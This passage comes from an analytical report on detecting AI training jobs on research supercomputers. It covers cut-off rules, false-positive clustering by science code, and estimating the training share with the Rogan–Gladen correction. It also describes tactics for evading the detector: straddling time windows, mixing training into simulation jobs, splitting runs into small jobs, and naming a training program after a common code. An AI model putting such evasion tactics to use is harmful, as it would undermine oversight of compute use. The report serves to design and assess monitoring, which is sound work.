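The operator can choose a cut-off other than one window or a majority. Donald, Gardner and Wiggins (1994), in *Cut-off Points for Aggregate Herd Testing in the Presence of Disease Clustering*, calculated how the choice of cut-off affects herd tests when some herds are more prone to errors than others. A higher cut-off wrongly condemns fewer healthy herds but misses more infected ones.

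The best cut-off also depends on what the tester wants to find. *Strategies for screening young stock for antibodies* compares cut-offs for tests of ten animals per herd. The best one was arguably two positive animals if herds with an intermediate level of antibodies counted as infected, and six if they didn't. Jobs that mix simulation with some retraining are like these intermediate herds. A majority rule fits well if only jobs that mainly train a model count as training. An inspector who wants to find any training at all needs a much lower cut-off and must accept more false alarms.

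A known majority rule is also easy to exploit. In one of Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the evader placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so training filled less than half of each. The same trick should work on whole jobs. Someone could train for 45% of a job and run a simulation for the rest, though this would use more than twice as much accelerator time as training alone.

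### Ignoring small jobs

Most jobs on Perlmutter are small, so a detector that ignored single-node jobs would have only 11,520 of the 75,703 to classify. If 90% of those are science without AI and the false positive rate is still 3.06%, the expected number of wrong flags is

11,520 × 0.90 × 0.0306 ≈ 317,

or about 10 a day instead of 67. The ignored jobs probably accounted for less than a tenth of the node-hours used, so little large-scale training could hide among them.

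Other research machines also run many small jobs. Sheinberg and colleagues found that 95% of 7,399 jobs run over ten days on a Princeton cluster requested a single GPU, so a detector that ignored single-GPU jobs would have had about 370 to classify. On Frontier, ignoring single-node jobs would still leave the 331,640 jobs in the 2024 list used by Graziani and colleagues. With the same 90% and 3.06%, a detector would have wrongly flagged about 25 of them a day.

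The 317 is less certain than the 2,085, because the large jobs may differ from the small ones in two ways. One is the mix of work. If training jobs tend to use several nodes, training makes up a higher share of the large jobs, which would slightly reduce the number of wrong flags and raise precision. If most multi-node jobs are simulations, precision would fall.

The other is the error rate. Nobody has measured it on multi-node jobs, and there are reasons to expect it to be higher. Average GPU utilisation on Perlmutter was highest for jobs on 33 to 512 GPUs, and busy GPUs are probably easier to mistake for training than idle ones. Sheinberg and colleagues also found highly periodic communication in the multi-GPU jobs they examined. If large simulations communicate this way too, they may look more like training than small ones do. A false positive rate of 20% on multi-node science jobs would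 bring the number of wrong flags back up to about 2,085, even if the detector ignored every single-node job.

A cut-off could also lead scientists to run smaller jobs to avoid an inspector's questions. They already have a good reason to keep jobs small, because the median wait on the Princeton cluster was nearly two hours for a single-GPU job and two days for a multi-GPU one. Splitting a large training run into single-node jobs is harder, because the nodes have to keep exchanging results, but the operator should probably still apply the cut-off to a user's combined jobs rather than to each one separately.

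### Errors that fall on one program

A single false positive rate also hides which scientists get the wrong flags. If w₁ is the fraction of all jobs that run science code 1 and f₁ is the false positive rate on that code, and so on for the other codes, then

wrongly flagged research jobs = N × (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …).

Suppose the detector always flags one simulation code that makes up 2% of Perlmutter's jobs and never flags any other. It would wrongly flag about 1,514 jobs a month. Its false positive rate across all science jobs would be 2.2%, which looks better than 3.06%, but all the false flags would fall on that code's users, who would be flagged every time they ran it.

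Clustering also makes the total much less predictable. In an invented example, Perlmutter's science jobs are split equally among 100 codes, and for each code the detector has a 3.06% chance of flagging every job and otherwise flags none. The expected number of wrong flags is still 2,085, but there is a 4% chance of none and a 9% chance of more than 4,000. The standard deviation is about 1,170, compared with 45 if each job were an independent trial. A detector could therefore do very well in one centre's trial and very badly in the next because the second centre runs different codes.

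VASP, the most common program on Perlmutter, could change the count by far the most. If a detector always flagged it, all 32,322 VASP jobs studied by Oztop and colleagues would be wrongly flagged. That might not happen, because three quarters of those jobs never used more than about 22% of the GPU's memory, and Rahman and Tajdari's detector relies heavily on peak memory use to distinguish AI from other work.

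Errors concentrated in one code are easier to deal with than scattered ones. The 32,322 jobs came from only 128 users, so the facility would need to talk to at most 128 people, and one announcement would probably be enough. It could then retrain the detector on recordings of VASP. Exempting every job whose program is named VASP would be quicker but much less safe, because a user can give a training program any name. A safer exemption would also require the job's readings to resemble those of known VASP runs.

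### Which inputs matter most

The next table compares how much the non-AI science share and the false positive rate each change the number of research jobs wrongly flagged per month on Perlmutter. It treats each job as one trial.

| Non-AI science share | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 53 | 1,590 |
| 95% | 72 | 2,158 |

Raising the share from 70% to 95% multiplies the count by 1.36, while raising the error rate from 0.1% to 3% multiplies it by 30. So for a machine like Perlmutter, testing the detector on the twenty most common codes would improve the estimate far more than another year of classifying projects.

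This isn't true in a mixed cloud, where non-AI science could plausibly take from 1% to 30% of accelerator time. That range also spans a factor of 30, so a cloud provider would need to measure both.

Precision is most sensitive to the training share when that share is small. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, doubling the share from 1% to 2% of jobs raises precision from 25% to 40%, while doubling it from 20% to 40% raises precision from 89% to 96%. An uncertainty of one percentage point in the training share therefore matters little in an AI company's data centre but a great deal on a machine that does almost no training.

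### Estimating the training share from the flags

A facility that runs a detector can also use the flags to estimate how much training it has. If q is the fraction of jobs flagged, p the training share, d the detection rate and g the false positive rate on all non-training jobs, then q = pd + (1 − p)g. Solving for p gives

p = (q − g)/(d − g).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the detector flags 10% of jobs and has the error rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, the estimate is (0.10 − 0.0306)/(0.989 − 0.0306), or 7.2%.

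The correction works badly when q is close to g, because nearly all the flags are then wrong and a small error in g can change the answer completely.

| Jobs flagged | Estimate if g is 2% | Estimate if g is 3.06% | Estimate if g is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 6.3% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 3.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% | −0.5% |

A negative share is impossible, so the last figure means the assumed error rates don't fit the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction with a classifier that has a 3.2% false positive rate, and sets the estimate to zero when the flagged fraction is below that rate. This avoids negative estimates, but a zero obtained this way doesn't prove that no training took place at a facility.

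An antibody survey in Santa Clara, California, had this problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Of 3,330 people tested, 50 were positive, or 1.5%. The test had given false positives for 2 of 401 people known not to have had the disease, or 0.5%. But with only 401 people, the true false positive rate could plausibly have been 1.5%, and then all 50 positives could have been false. Toulis (2020), in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, concluded that the Californian data were compatible with anywhere from 0% to 2% of people having had the disease. The same method gave a much more useful range of 13% to 17% for New York, where infection was far more common.

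The number of known negatives in the test can matter more than the size of the survey. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) works through a survey of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3% of whom tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from estimating the false positive rate from only 32 people without HIV.

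A supercomputer would have the same difficulty because it has many jobs but few test runs. With 75,703 jobs, chance variation in q hardly matters. The 7.2% estimate would have a standard error of about 0.7 points if g came from 537 independent runs, or about 2 points if only the 65 scientific runs were relevant.

The error rates must also apply to the same unit as the flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns against mixing units. Suppose the operator flags any job with at least one positive window, the correlation between windows is 0.3, and the detector flags 35% of jobs. Using the window rate of 3.06% for g gives a training share of 33%. The correct rate for whole jobs is 29%, which gives a training share of about 8% if the detector catches all the training.

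Even a correctly measured g can go out of date. If a code that the detector always flags grows from 2% to 4% of jobs, q might rise from 10% to 12%, and the estimated training share would rise from 7.2% to 9.3% even though the amount of training had not changed.

A facility doesn't need g if it checks a random sample of the flagged jobs. If staff check 200 and find that 142 were training, precision is 71%, and the training share is q × precision/d = 0.10 × 0.71/0.989, or 7.2% again. The standard error from sampling is only about 0.3 percentage points, and the estimate doesn't depend on which codes cause the mistakes. It still depends on d, which could be much too high if some users disguise their training, and on users telling the truth about what they ran.
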